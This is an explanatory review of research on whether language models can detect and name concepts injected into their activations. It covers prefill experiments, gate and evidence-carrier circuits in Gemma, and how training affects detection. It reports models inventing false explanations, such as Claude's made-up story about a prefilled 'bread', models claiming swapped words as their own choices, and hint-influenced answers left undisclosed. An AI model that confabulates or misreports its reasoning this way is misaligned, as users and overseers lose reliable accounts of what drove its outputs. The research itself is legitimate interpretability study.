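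Adding the document raised the mutual information from 0.61 bits to 1.05 bits, roughly enough to tell which half of the list contained the concept. Both figures are logit lens readings from near the end of the model. The information falls again in the last layers, so the model's actual answers contain less.

The average also hides large differences between concepts. The following results are from layer 62 with the informative document, after Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the "no injection" option:

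| Concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Average probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Across the nine concepts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for a random guess. But about three-quarters of its guesses were "programming" or "truth" whichever concept had been injected, so its near-perfect scores on those two are weaker evidence of recognition than they look. The result for "love" is better evidence that the model could identify some of what was injected, because it chose "love" about eight times as often when that concept had been injected as it did on average. For "bread", the model seems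 to have had no usable information.

Prompts that made the model more likely to say "yes" after an injection also tended to raise mutual information, with a correlation of 0.68 across 24 versions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this to suggest that detection and identification draw on a common ability in this model. However, the correlation uses only answers from injection trials, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" to everything also scores well. A poetic prompt that asked whether anything was "echoing" produced the highest mutual information, 1.66 bits, but detection under that prompt was no better than chance. The correlations in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were 0.23 and 0.19, neither significant.

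The informative document also affected the two larger models differently. Qwen2.5 72B detected injections well with it, but Llama 3.3 70B began to claim injections on 97% of clean trials, so its reports no longer showed detection.

#### A lingering effect is not yet recognition

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the injected concept leaves traces that outlast the injection, but they dispute that these traces show the model recognizing what was injected. If the stored results from the first turn still contain something related to love, they may make the model more likely to pick "love" when it compares the options. The model would then choose correctly without having registered love as an intrusion. Similarly, a person who has just heard a song about the sea might pick "ocean" from a list without realizing why.

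Pearson-Vogel and colleagues now accept this limit. They still hold that an anomaly signal without content could not by itself let the model pick one concept out of nine, and their results support this. But such a signal, together with a lingering trace of the concept, could produce both the "yes" and the correct choice. The experiment shows that the model's later processing can use information about the content, but leaves open whether the process that detects the injection has that information.

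A model can also fail to report a state that a simple measurement reveals. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected directions for pain, sadness and fear into models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The models could choose one of the three emotions, a non-emotional change or no change. Qwen2.5-32B named injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations just before the report, distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy across the models.

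The smaller models could also learn to use this information. After Ferrara trained a small set of added weights on examples with the right answers, the models named the state correctly on every held-out task. Without such training, the information was present in the models but did not reach their reports.

Ferrara's experiment provides less evidence about detection, because the models hardly detected anything. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B at the highest injection strength, with a prompt modeled on Lindsey's. In 8 of 120 trials, it signaled a change when it had access to the injected state but not when it was given only the altered text. It named pain in 4 of the 120 trials with access to the state, compared with 3 with the text alone. This matches the pattern Lederman and Mahowald found, but it rests on very few cases.

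### Which models separate detection from identification?

A direct test of the steering explanation is to inject the same vector and ask for a word without mentioning injected thoughts. If steering alone accounts for correct names, the model should name the concept about as often as it does when the prompt mentions them. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran this comparison on models that accept both images and text. In the main condition, they showed the model a plain gray image and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. In the comparison condition, they asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind.

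Five of their six models followed the comparison prompt:

| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the exact word | Names the word from steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

The gap between detection and identification is even clearer in Qwen3-VL-8B than in the large Qwen model. It reported most injections but gave the right word in only about one report in twenty, and it produced the word more often when nobody mentioned injected thoughts. It also reported 9.3% of injections in random directions, so a few of its detections may reflect disturbance of any kind. The two models at the bottom of the table rarely reported an injection, so their low naming scores provide little evidence on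 this question.

Gemma 3 27B is the exception. About 70% of its reports included the exact word, and it named the concept nearly ten times as often as under steering alone, so a general tendency to say the injected word cannot explain the result. But the vector was still present while Gemma wrote its answer, and a blank labeled "thought" may simply make it more likely to name the concept than a request for the first word that comes to mind does.

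Macar and colleagues' results on the same model support this caution. They began Gemma's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it continue. In a set of 100 concepts, Gemma named the right one 57.7% of the time, although it detected only 39.5% of injections when it could answer freely. Gemma can therefore name some injected concepts when its answer is started this way, even if it would not have reported the injection otherwise.

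Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma detected injections best at middle layers, while this forced naming kept improving towards the late layers. Detection and naming were positively correlated only when the injection was at a middle or late layer. They trace detection and naming to mostly separate parts of the model, with possible overlap at some layers.

The evidence that detection and naming are separate is strongest in Qwen3-235B, the only model on which Lederman and Mahowald ran all four experiments. Llama 3.1 405B shares the low naming rate and the preference for "apple", but its detection and naming peak at the same layer, and priming affects them by similar amounts. In Gemma 3 27B, detection and naming often succeed together, but one can succeed without the other. Training narrows the gap, but all of Rivera and Africa's trained models still detected more injections than they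 named. Whether the two are separate in Claude is unknown, because Lindsey's main success rate combines them.

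## How do models explain words and thoughts they did not choose?

In the injected-thoughts experiment, the user warns the model that someone may interfere with it. Lindsey also ran an experiment without this warning, in which he wrote a word into Claude's reply and the user then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave for the word could be entirely made up.

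### The prefill experiment

The user asks Claude to read a line, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly on a wall, and immediately give the word it is thinking about. Lindsey prefills the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and the user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually apologizes and calls the word an accident. Its training may contribute to this response, because people use prefills to get around a model's refusals and Claude has learned to resist them.

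To say whether it intended "bread", Claude has to judge whether it would have said the word. It might reread the line and work out afresh what it would have answered, or it might consult activations from before "bread" appeared, when it was already predicting its reply. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so Lindsey changed the activations without changing the text. He injected the concept vector for "bread" while Claude processed the line about the painting, before the prefilled word. Claude then accepted "bread" as intended more often.

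Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of lines and words, at injection strengths from 1 to 16 and at layers throughout the model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply accepted or disowned the word. In Opus 4.1, the injection clearly reduced apologies within a certain range of layers, most strongly slightly past the middle of the model.

Several controls help explain why the injection made Claude accept the word. Injecting the matching concept, "bread", reduced apologies more than injecting an unrelated one, which suggests that Claude was not responding to just any disturbance. The injection had no similar effect during the user's follow-up question, so it probably did not just make Claude more willing to claim the word under questioning. Lindsey also asked Claude to repeat the line word for word, in case the injection had made it misread the text. In a related test with the same lines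 and vectors, Opus 4.1 could repeat the line at moderate injection strengths while also naming the injected concept.

The layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through the model, was not effective here. Lindsey concludes that Claude uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. These are each model's best results, as with the detection rates, so luck may have inflated them somewhat.

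### A real check and an invented reason

The controls support the claim that Claude's earlier activations influenced its verdict on the word, because the verdict changed when those activations changed, although the text stayed the same. In the terms used earlier, the verdict is grounded in an internal state.

It is less clear what that state represents. Anthropic describes Claude as checking its "intentions", meaning its internal record of what it planned to say. But Lindsey injected the vector while Claude was reading the line, so he may have planted an association between the painting and bread rather than a plan to say "bread". When the user then asks about the word, Claude could work out again what the line brings to mind and arrive at "bread" because its activations were altered. Lindsey allows that the model could consult anything from an early reading of the text to a finished prediction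 of its reply. On any of these accounts, Claude's verdict depends on something a reader of the transcript cannot see.

Separate evidence indicates that models settle on part of a reply before they write it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is close to zero when a model is almost certain of the next token and rises as its predictions spread over more options. Post-trained models given an open-ended prompt had largely settled on a topic before the first word, and a prefill on another topic raised their entropy. Models were also more certain when reading their own text than when reading another model's. This difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in models with about 70 billion.

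These reactions occur whether or not anyone asks about them. The models could also report whether a reply contained a prefill, but Asvin G. and Lindsey found that this relied on a different mechanism, which becomes active only just before the answer. A model can therefore react to text it did not write without using the mechanism for reporting it.

Claude's explanation of the word has no such support. After accepting "bread", Opus 4.1 said it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after the line about the crooked painting. The actual cause was Lindsey's injection. The model then backed away from this explanation as bizarre. In another example, it confidently gave a more plausible one. The claim to have meant the word is also wrong, since Claude never wrote it, but that claim depends on a state that was present, while nothing in the experiment connects the short story to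 any state.

We don't know how often Claude invents such reasons, because Lindsey counted only whether it accepted the word. He also cut the replies off after 20 tokens, which is enough to accept or disown a word but leaves little room to invent a reason.

Even Claude's usual answer, "accident", is not quite right. It suggests that Claude made a mistake, but somebody else wrote the word, and the question offers no option that fits. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models more directly whether someone tampered with their earlier turns, and allows only "me" or "not me" as an answer. This question tests whether the model recognizes the text as its own and does not invite an explanation.

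### Other alterations, other stories

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, and the model had to continue from there. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of the replies contained a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% mentioned a substitution, and some of those did so only by luck. One model's list of the days of the week included "hammock", and the model wrote that it should be replaced with "Sunday".

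Some models wrote as if they had chosen the word. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had used "scarf" to try to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for "rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5-14B called "doormat" a typo in the user's question. Cetoli describes such stories as typical of replies that engage with the odd word, but gives examples rather than a count.

The test was also hard, because nobody asked the models what had happened and the program kept replacing "the" in whatever explanation they attempted. Most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Cetoli found that all 19 models became less certain of the words that followed a replacement, and he takes this as evidence that they registered it internally. But any text predictor should become less certain after "scarf" appears where "the" belongs, so this does not show that the models recognized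 interference.

At least one study has counted invented explanations of altered activations. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, planted a topic in six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone would treat "quark" as the user's request. Ou then added warnings to the prompt. In one small model, 29% of the reasoning written after a warning explained the conflict by inventing a story that the user had changed their mind or made a mistake. The other 71% asserted the planted topic without explaining the conflict.

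The model invented these stories more often when the warnings were more explicit. It did so in 8% of cases after a vague warning that something was off, and in 46% after a warning that named the real topic. This suggests that the model invents a story mainly when the text contains a contradiction to resolve. With no warning, it had nothing to explain and started directly on the wrong haiku.

Models can also produce reasons for decisions that researchers have changed. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers steered two reasoning models using a direction found in activations from before the visible reasoning began. On one benchmark, steering in one direction changed both models' decisions more than 53% of the time. In most of these cases, the models invented support for the new decision or overrode a constraint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly found that models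 steered towards wrong answers sometimes confabulated their reasoning and sometimes gave reasoning that did not lead to their answer. Hallucinations became relatively more common as the steering got stronger, so part of the false content may come from general damage to the model's reasoning. These models wrote their reasons before the answer, so the reasons may have helped to produce it, which Claude's short story about bread could not have done.

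A person who read one of Cetoli's transcripts without knowing about the experiment would probably also guess that "rowboat" was a typo or a joke, because both are far more common than a program that swaps words. The guess is reasonable, but the model wrongly presents it as a memory. "I was trying to be playful" describes an earlier intention that the model would not have had.

### Which details of a report can anyone check?

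Reports of injected thoughts mix well-supported and unsupported claims in the same way. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and then added several details.

| Claim in the report | Can the experiment confirm it? |
|---|---|
| There is an injected thought | Yes. The model made no such claim in 100 control trials. |
| It is about constellations | Yes, although the vector may have supplied the word by steering the reply. |
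| It is specifically about Orion and the Big Dipper | No. The vector came from the word "constellations" alone. |
| These appear "vividly" | No. Nobody checked whether such descriptions change with the strength of the injection. |
| Nothing in the conversation explains the thought | Yes, but anyone who reads the conversation can see that. |
| It is as if someone had turned the concept on | Yes, but the prompt had already said that someone might. |

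The last claim in the table is true but not clearly grounded. The same goes for a report in which Opus 4.1, with "poetry" injected, described something "arriving from outside my usual generative process". The concept did come from outside, but here too the model could have taken the description from the prompt. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the model describes only injected concepts as foreign, and not those that came up naturally in the conversation.

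A claim about intensity, such as the "overly intense" thought about capital letters, would need a different test. The experimenter could vary the injection strength, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the descriptions change with the strength. Claims about feelings are even harder to test. In Lindsey's examples with vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", the model claimed to be having an emotional response, but he says his experiment was not designed to establish whether anything in the model corresponds to that claim.

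Lindsey reversed the direction of some concept vectors and found that, at a strength of 4, Opus 4.1 noticed them about as well as ordinary ones. For these and for random vectors, it named things like "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. Nobody knows what such vectors mean to the model, so the names can't be checked. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, much as Lederman and Mahowald's models fell back on "apple", but he points out that the detection may still be genuine.

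### How people explain choices they did not make

Psychologists found false explanations of this kind in people long before anyone tested language models. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes one of the experiments behind Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but they talked about differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

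In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that this kind of evidence compares what individuals say with an effect measured across a group (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). Suppose 40 people in 100 choose the pair on the right. About 25 would have chosen it by chance, so position swayed roughly 15 of the 40, but nobody can tell which 15. We therefore cannot show that any particular person was mistaken in not mentioning position. The objection does not defend the explanations people did give, which cited differences in quality, because the stockings were identical.

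Experiments on choice blindness avoid this problem because the researchers know what each person chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, they secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked people to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

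Wu repeated the idea with text. Fifty people read pairs of AI-written replies and chose the better one from each. Four times per person, Wu showed only the rejected reply on the next page, labeled it as the participant's choice, and asked for a justification. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

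The 9% probably understates how much people noticed. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the manipulation afterwards without having objected during the task. Some justifications also fitted the original choice better than the reply on the screen. Some participants may not have had a firm preference in the first place, since participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same replies only 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

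Other work suggests that people combine internal evidence with what they are told. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues, who gave people misleading feedback about their decisions through a brain-computer interface. The feedback influenced people's reports more when their internal evidence was weak, and they could be highly confident in a wrong report. So a person who gives a false explanation may still have had some access to the decision.

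The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's studies of split-brain patients are closer to Lindsey's experiment, because the researchers controlled the real cause of an action and kept it from the part of the brain that explained it. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the patients' two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In a well-known case, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, and he built the explanation from the claw and the shovel. But such patients are rare, and their brains are far from typical.

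#### Where the comparison breaks down

People who defend the wrong face in a choice blindness experiment fail to check it against their earlier choice, whereas Claude usually disowns the prefilled word "bread". It accepts the word more readily only after Lindsey has planted evidence for it in the activations that the check relies on. This does not mean Claude is better at the task than people, because "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting, while both faces were plausible choices.

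A model can also reread the conversation to check what it chose. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two replies and give their reasons, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But the models could still see their earlier answers. When Wu had them give only a choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some of the models had been comparing the claim with their written reasons. By Lindsey's criteria, that comparison would not count as introspective awareness.

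A model could learn the style of human rationalization from its training text without sharing the process that produces it in people. Post-training also makes models more agreeable, which Ou suspects is why the invented stories about the user were so charitable.

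## What inside the model produces the detection?

In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, an injected concept seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening a default "no". Macar and colleagues traced this effect through the model's layers and found that many small signals, each sensitive to a different kind of change, together suppress later signals that favor "no".

When Lindsey published his experiments on Claude, he speculated that the mechanism might be an anomaly detector, a part of the model that becomes active when the activations depart from their expected values. Those values depend on the prompt. For example, activity related to bread is normal in a recipe but odd in a question about injected thoughts. A working detector therefore has to be more complicated than a single layer with one neuron for each direction in which the activations might deviate, which could work if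 the expected values were always the same.

Lindsey also pointed out that models never encounter concept injection in training, so any such mechanism must have developed for another purpose. He thought the most mundane explanation of his results was that models have several narrow circuits, some of which may rely on mechanisms unrelated to introspection.

### What the circuit has to explain

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials per concept. The model detected 38.2% of the injections on average, but the rate ranged from 0% for 63 concepts to at least 90% for 55 others. It detected "garlic" in 100% of trials and "bread" in 91%, but never detected "silk", "mirrors" or "monuments". The concepts it detected best tended to be concrete and sensory, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns.

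Gemma and Qwen3-235B kept detecting injections without false claims when the prompt let them talk about any concept, or told them that injections were rare and asked them to be cautious. They detected fewer injections and made more false claims when the prompt didn't mention injections, or described them vaguely as "strong associations". Gemma also began falsely reporting injections when the question appeared inside a story about an AI.

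Gemma's 0% false-positive rate with the original prompt applies to trials numbered 1 to 10. Even with that prompt, some other trial numbers systematically produce false claims. For example, "Trial 30" reliably leads the model to report an injected thought about apples.

### Gates and evidence carriers

Each layer of the model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each token position separately. To find out which parts matter, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one part at a time with its average output from control trials, in which nothing was injected. Replacing the attention output of a single layer hardly affected detection. Replacing the MLP output in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only part that significantly raised detection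 when they copied its output from an injection trial into a control trial.

An MLP's output mixes many things together. To separate them, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of each MLP. The transcoders break the MLPs' computation into features, about 262,000 per layer. Each feature activates in response to some pattern in the residual stream and then adds its own direction to the stream. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

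They scored each feature by how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No":

score = (w · u) × activation

Here w is the direction that the feature adds to the stream, and u is the direction that raises the score of "Yes" relative to "No". The 200 features with the most negative scores are the candidates for what Macar and colleagues call gates. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, it is most active when nothing has been injected, and its activation falls when the experimenter injects a concept vector or the same vector in reverse.

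A single feature can't produce this pattern, because it responds to change in only one direction. Macar and colleagues therefore searched for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these evidence carriers, concentrated in the layers just after the injection. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts, including several that are normally active around interjections in informal writing.

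### What happens when the concept is "bread"

An injection of "bread" affects the answer in the following steps:

1. Before the injection, the gates are active at the end of the user's question. They favor "No", and in a control trial the model answers that it detects nothing.
2. The experimenter adds the "bread" vector at layer 37. Features related to food become active there, along with others that have no particular connection to bread.
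3. These features activate evidence carriers in the next layers.
4. The evidence carriers add directions to the residual stream that reduce the activation of the gates.
5. The gates now favor "No" less strongly, so "Yes" becomes the more likely answer.

A toy version with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose that "Yes" would lead "No" by 1 point if the gate were silent, and that the gate reduces this lead by 3 times its activation. The activation is 1 minus the total evidence from the carriers, and it can't go below 0:

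g = max(0, 1 − e)

lead of "Yes" = 1 − 3g

Without an injection, e is 0 and g is 1, so the lead is −2 and the model answers "No". If "bread" activates eight carriers that contribute 0.1 each, the evidence e is 0.8, the gate's activation g falls to 0.2, and the lead rises to 0.4, so the model answers "Yes". With seven carriers active the lead is still 0.1, but with only one it is −1.7, so the answer changes only when enough carriers are active.

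In this toy model, the evidence can affect the answer only by lowering the gate. If an experimenter sets g back to 1, the lead returns to −2 and the answer returns to "No", even though the "bread" vector is still there and all eight carriers are still active.

### How well the circuit holds up

Macar and colleagues ran this test on the real model. To reset a feature, they added (T − F) × w to the MLP's output, where F is the feature's current activation, T is its activation in a control trial, and w is the direction the feature adds to the stream. They also measured forced identification, which is how often the model gives the correct name when its answer starts with a prewritten "yes".

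| Features reset to their uninjected values | Detection | Forced identification |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked gates (up to 200) | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. Most of the information the model uses to name the concept must therefore reach the answer by another route. This fits the separation between noticing and naming in the behavioral experiments. Resetting the carriers reduced correct naming more than resetting the gates did, probably because many carriers contain information about the concept.

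The circuit doesn't account for all the detections. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal values, the model still said "yes" on about 10% of injections. When they did the reverse and copied gate values from injection trials into control trials, the model claimed an injection at most 25.1% of the time. When they copied the evidence carriers' values instead, it did so only about 10.5% of the time.

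Resetting the gates was also partly bound to produce more "No" answers, because Macar and colleagues chose features that favor "No". The injection had lowered these features' activations, and returning them to normal was enough to remove most detections, which is more informative. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly favor "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so detection seems to depend much more on weaker support for "No" than on stronger support for "Yes".

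The link between carriers and gates has more direct support. When Macar and colleagues reset all the carriers for the top-ranked gate, its activation roughly doubled for the six concepts they examined, including "monuments", which the model never detects. Their explanation is that the carriers suppress the gate for such concepts, but not enough. That may be true, but the correlation between this gate's activation and detection is only −0.228, so the gate alone explains about 5% of the variation in detection. A statistical model based on 4,500 features from the layers after the injection explained 62% of the variation between concepts. The difference between "garlic" and "silk" is evidently spread over many features.

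### Why a single "yes" direction is not enough

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". Let d be a direction that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The effect of an injected vector v would then depend on how far it points along d, which is the product v · d. Reversing the vector reverses the sign:

(−v) · d = −(v · d)

If v makes "yes" more likely, −v must make it less likely, so at most one of two opposite vectors could lead to detection.

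Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one concept's vector from another's and injecting the difference in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well, and in 3.2% of 1,000 pairs that it detected poorly. This is consistent with Lindsey's finding that Opus 4.1 noticed reversed concept vectors about as well as ordinary ones.

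Gates and evidence carriers can produce this result. Suppose x is the amount of activity along some axis, with one carrier for positive values and another for negative ones:

g = max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

The gate's activation is 1 when x is 0 and falls to 0.2 when x is 0.8 or −0.8. Either change in x can allow the model to answer "yes".

However, in more than three-quarters of the well-detected pairs, at most one direction worked, which is consistent with a single "yes" direction. Macar and colleagues accept that one direction matters considerably. They took the average difference between the well-detected and poorly detected vectors and swapped that component between the two groups. Detection of the normally well-detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they swapped everything except that component, it fell to 44.4%, so both parts of the vector affect detection to a similar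 degree.

The exchanged component seems to be related to confidence. The logit lens associates one end with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". Steering Gemma towards the factual end makes its replies more assertive in general. So some vectors may raise the detection rate by making the model more assertive, whether or not it has detected anything unusual.

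### Do other models have a similar circuit?

The evidence for gates and evidence carriers comes almost entirely from Gemma 3 27B, because few other open models have suitable transcoders. It is also not independent of the original injection experiments, because Macar and colleagues did the work in Anthropic's fellowship program and Lindsey is a co-author.

Zou and colleagues criticize the reliance on transcoders because features in a separately trained approximation may not match the model's own computation. They also object to using another language model to grade the answers. The first criticism applies to the division into gates and carriers, but not to the layer-45 result, which came from replacing the output of the model's actual MLP.

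Zou and colleagues looked for a mechanism in three smaller models, using a different task. They listed ten words in the prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model to give the number of the affected word or answer "none". They then studied attention heads, the separate units within each attention part that choose which earlier tokens to draw information from. In each model, they selected a group of 32 heads in the middle layers and reset them to their uninjected values:

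| Model | "None" after an injection | "None" after resetting the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% |

One or two heads in a later layer mainly determine which position the model reports. Zou and colleagues call these router heads and the 32 earlier ones gate heads. They copied the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

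As in the larger Gemma model, whether the model reports a change and what it reports about the change depend on different parts of the network. But the parts themselves differ between the two circuits. Macar and colleagues found no attention head that mattered much individually, while Zou and colleagues did not examine how MLPs process the signal. The tasks may explain some of the difference. When the injection affects one word in a list, attention has to carry information about that word's position to the end of the prompt before the model can answer.

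Zou and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why models miss some concepts. They compared concepts that the models located accurately with ones they located poorly, all injected at the same relative strength. For the accurately located concepts, the main change reaching the gate heads was only 8% to 22% larger, but the heads' response to it was 20% to 80% better aligned. A model may therefore fail to report a concept because the heads respond poorly to that kind of change, even when the change is large. The sample was favorable, because the main tests used only concepts from the 300 that each model had located best.

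### Which stage of training produces it?

Before post-training, Gemma cannot distinguish injection trials from control trials. Macar and colleagues found that the base model claimed an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials. Post-training barely changed the rate in injection trials, which was about 38% at the same layer, but reduced the rate in control trials to zero.

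To narrow down which stage of training produces the detection, researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public versions from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The model still made many false claims after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it made almost none and detected a moderate share of the injections.

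Macar and colleagues then retrained the supervised version themselves with 5,000 pairs of replies. They measured discrimination as the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so a negative number means the model claimed injections more often in control trials than in injection trials.

| Additional training | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
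| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The gain appears to come from learning to prefer one reply over another. Good examples alone do not explain it, since the model saw the same preferred replies in the second and third rows. The subject of the replies matters less. Training on pairs about mathematics alone raised discrimination to +7.8 points, and training on pairs about code alone raised it to +8.3. A model can therefore learn some of this ability without training on anything that resembles introspection.

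DPO is not a complete explanation, though. Its effect on OLMo disappeared when Macar and colleagues used a setting that kept the model closer to its starting point. When they applied DPO to Gemma's base model, discrimination reached at most +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's own assistant. They do not know how preference training produces the ability or what else in Google's training contributes to it.

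The gates show a similar change. The top-ranked gate responds to injections in either direction in the finished Gemma, but much less clearly in the base model. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than merely revealing an existing one. However, they examined both versions with transcoders trained on the finished model, which may describe the base model less accurately.

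### A hidden ability or a lower threshold?

Gemma can detect injections more often than it usually does. Macar and colleagues found that weakening the model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at an injection strength of 2, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still worked in the altered model, so they are not simply part of its refusal mechanism.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the model has an ability that its training to deny inner states normally suppresses. Another possibility is that the altered model simply needs less evidence before it answers "yes". Signal-detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that the internal evidence varies from trial to trial and that the model answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. How well the evidence itself separates the two kinds of trials is called d′:

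d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For the altered model, d′ is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. With the same d′ and a detection rate of 10.8%, the original model would have a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, or one false claim in roughly 850 control trials. A rate that low would be easy to mistake for zero, so a lower threshold could account for the whole change. This calculation is rough because detection rates for individual concepts cluster near 0% and above 90%, and a single bell curve doesn't fit that pattern well.

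The detections would be just as real if they came from a lower threshold. Detections rose by 53 points, while false positives rose by 7. If the model's activations contained no usable evidence of the injection, both should have risen equally. The original model must already have had much of the evidence, even if it did not become better at separating trials with an injection from trials without one.

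A separate experiment supports the idea that learned denials reduce detection. Macar and colleagues trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies. The preferred reply accepted that the model has some functional counterpart to human inner states, and the rejected reply denied it. At an injection strength of 2, all five models got better at distinguishing injections from control trials, with false positives close to zero. Training on pairs that favored an emotional writing style instead produced many more false claims.

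The best evidence for a hidden ability comes from a trained bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that Macar and colleagues added at layer 29 in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and reports that also named the right concept rose by 54.7 points, still with no false positives. The bias vector is the same in every trial, so it contains no information about whether anything has been injected, and the model's own weights have to distinguish the trials. This is more persuasive than the high detection rates of Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned models, because their training changed the processing at many points.

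The bias vector also has some of the same effects as a lower threshold. The logit lens shows that it favors "YES" in the layers after it is added, and the top-ranked gate contributes less when the vector is present. But the vector may also change how later layers respond to an injection.

The bias vector does not improve self-knowledge in general. Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma could recognize replies that someone else had written for it, and its success rate fell from 36.3% to 16.1% with the vector. They also gave it multiple-choice questions containing hints and looked at cases where the hint changed its answer. With the vector, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 44.6% to 19.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

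The explanations were also about half as long, which left less room to mention a hint. Macar and colleagues suspect that the short, confident sentences they used to train the vector caused this. Even so, the vector made Gemma worse at disclosing what had influenced its answers, while making it much better at reporting injected concepts.

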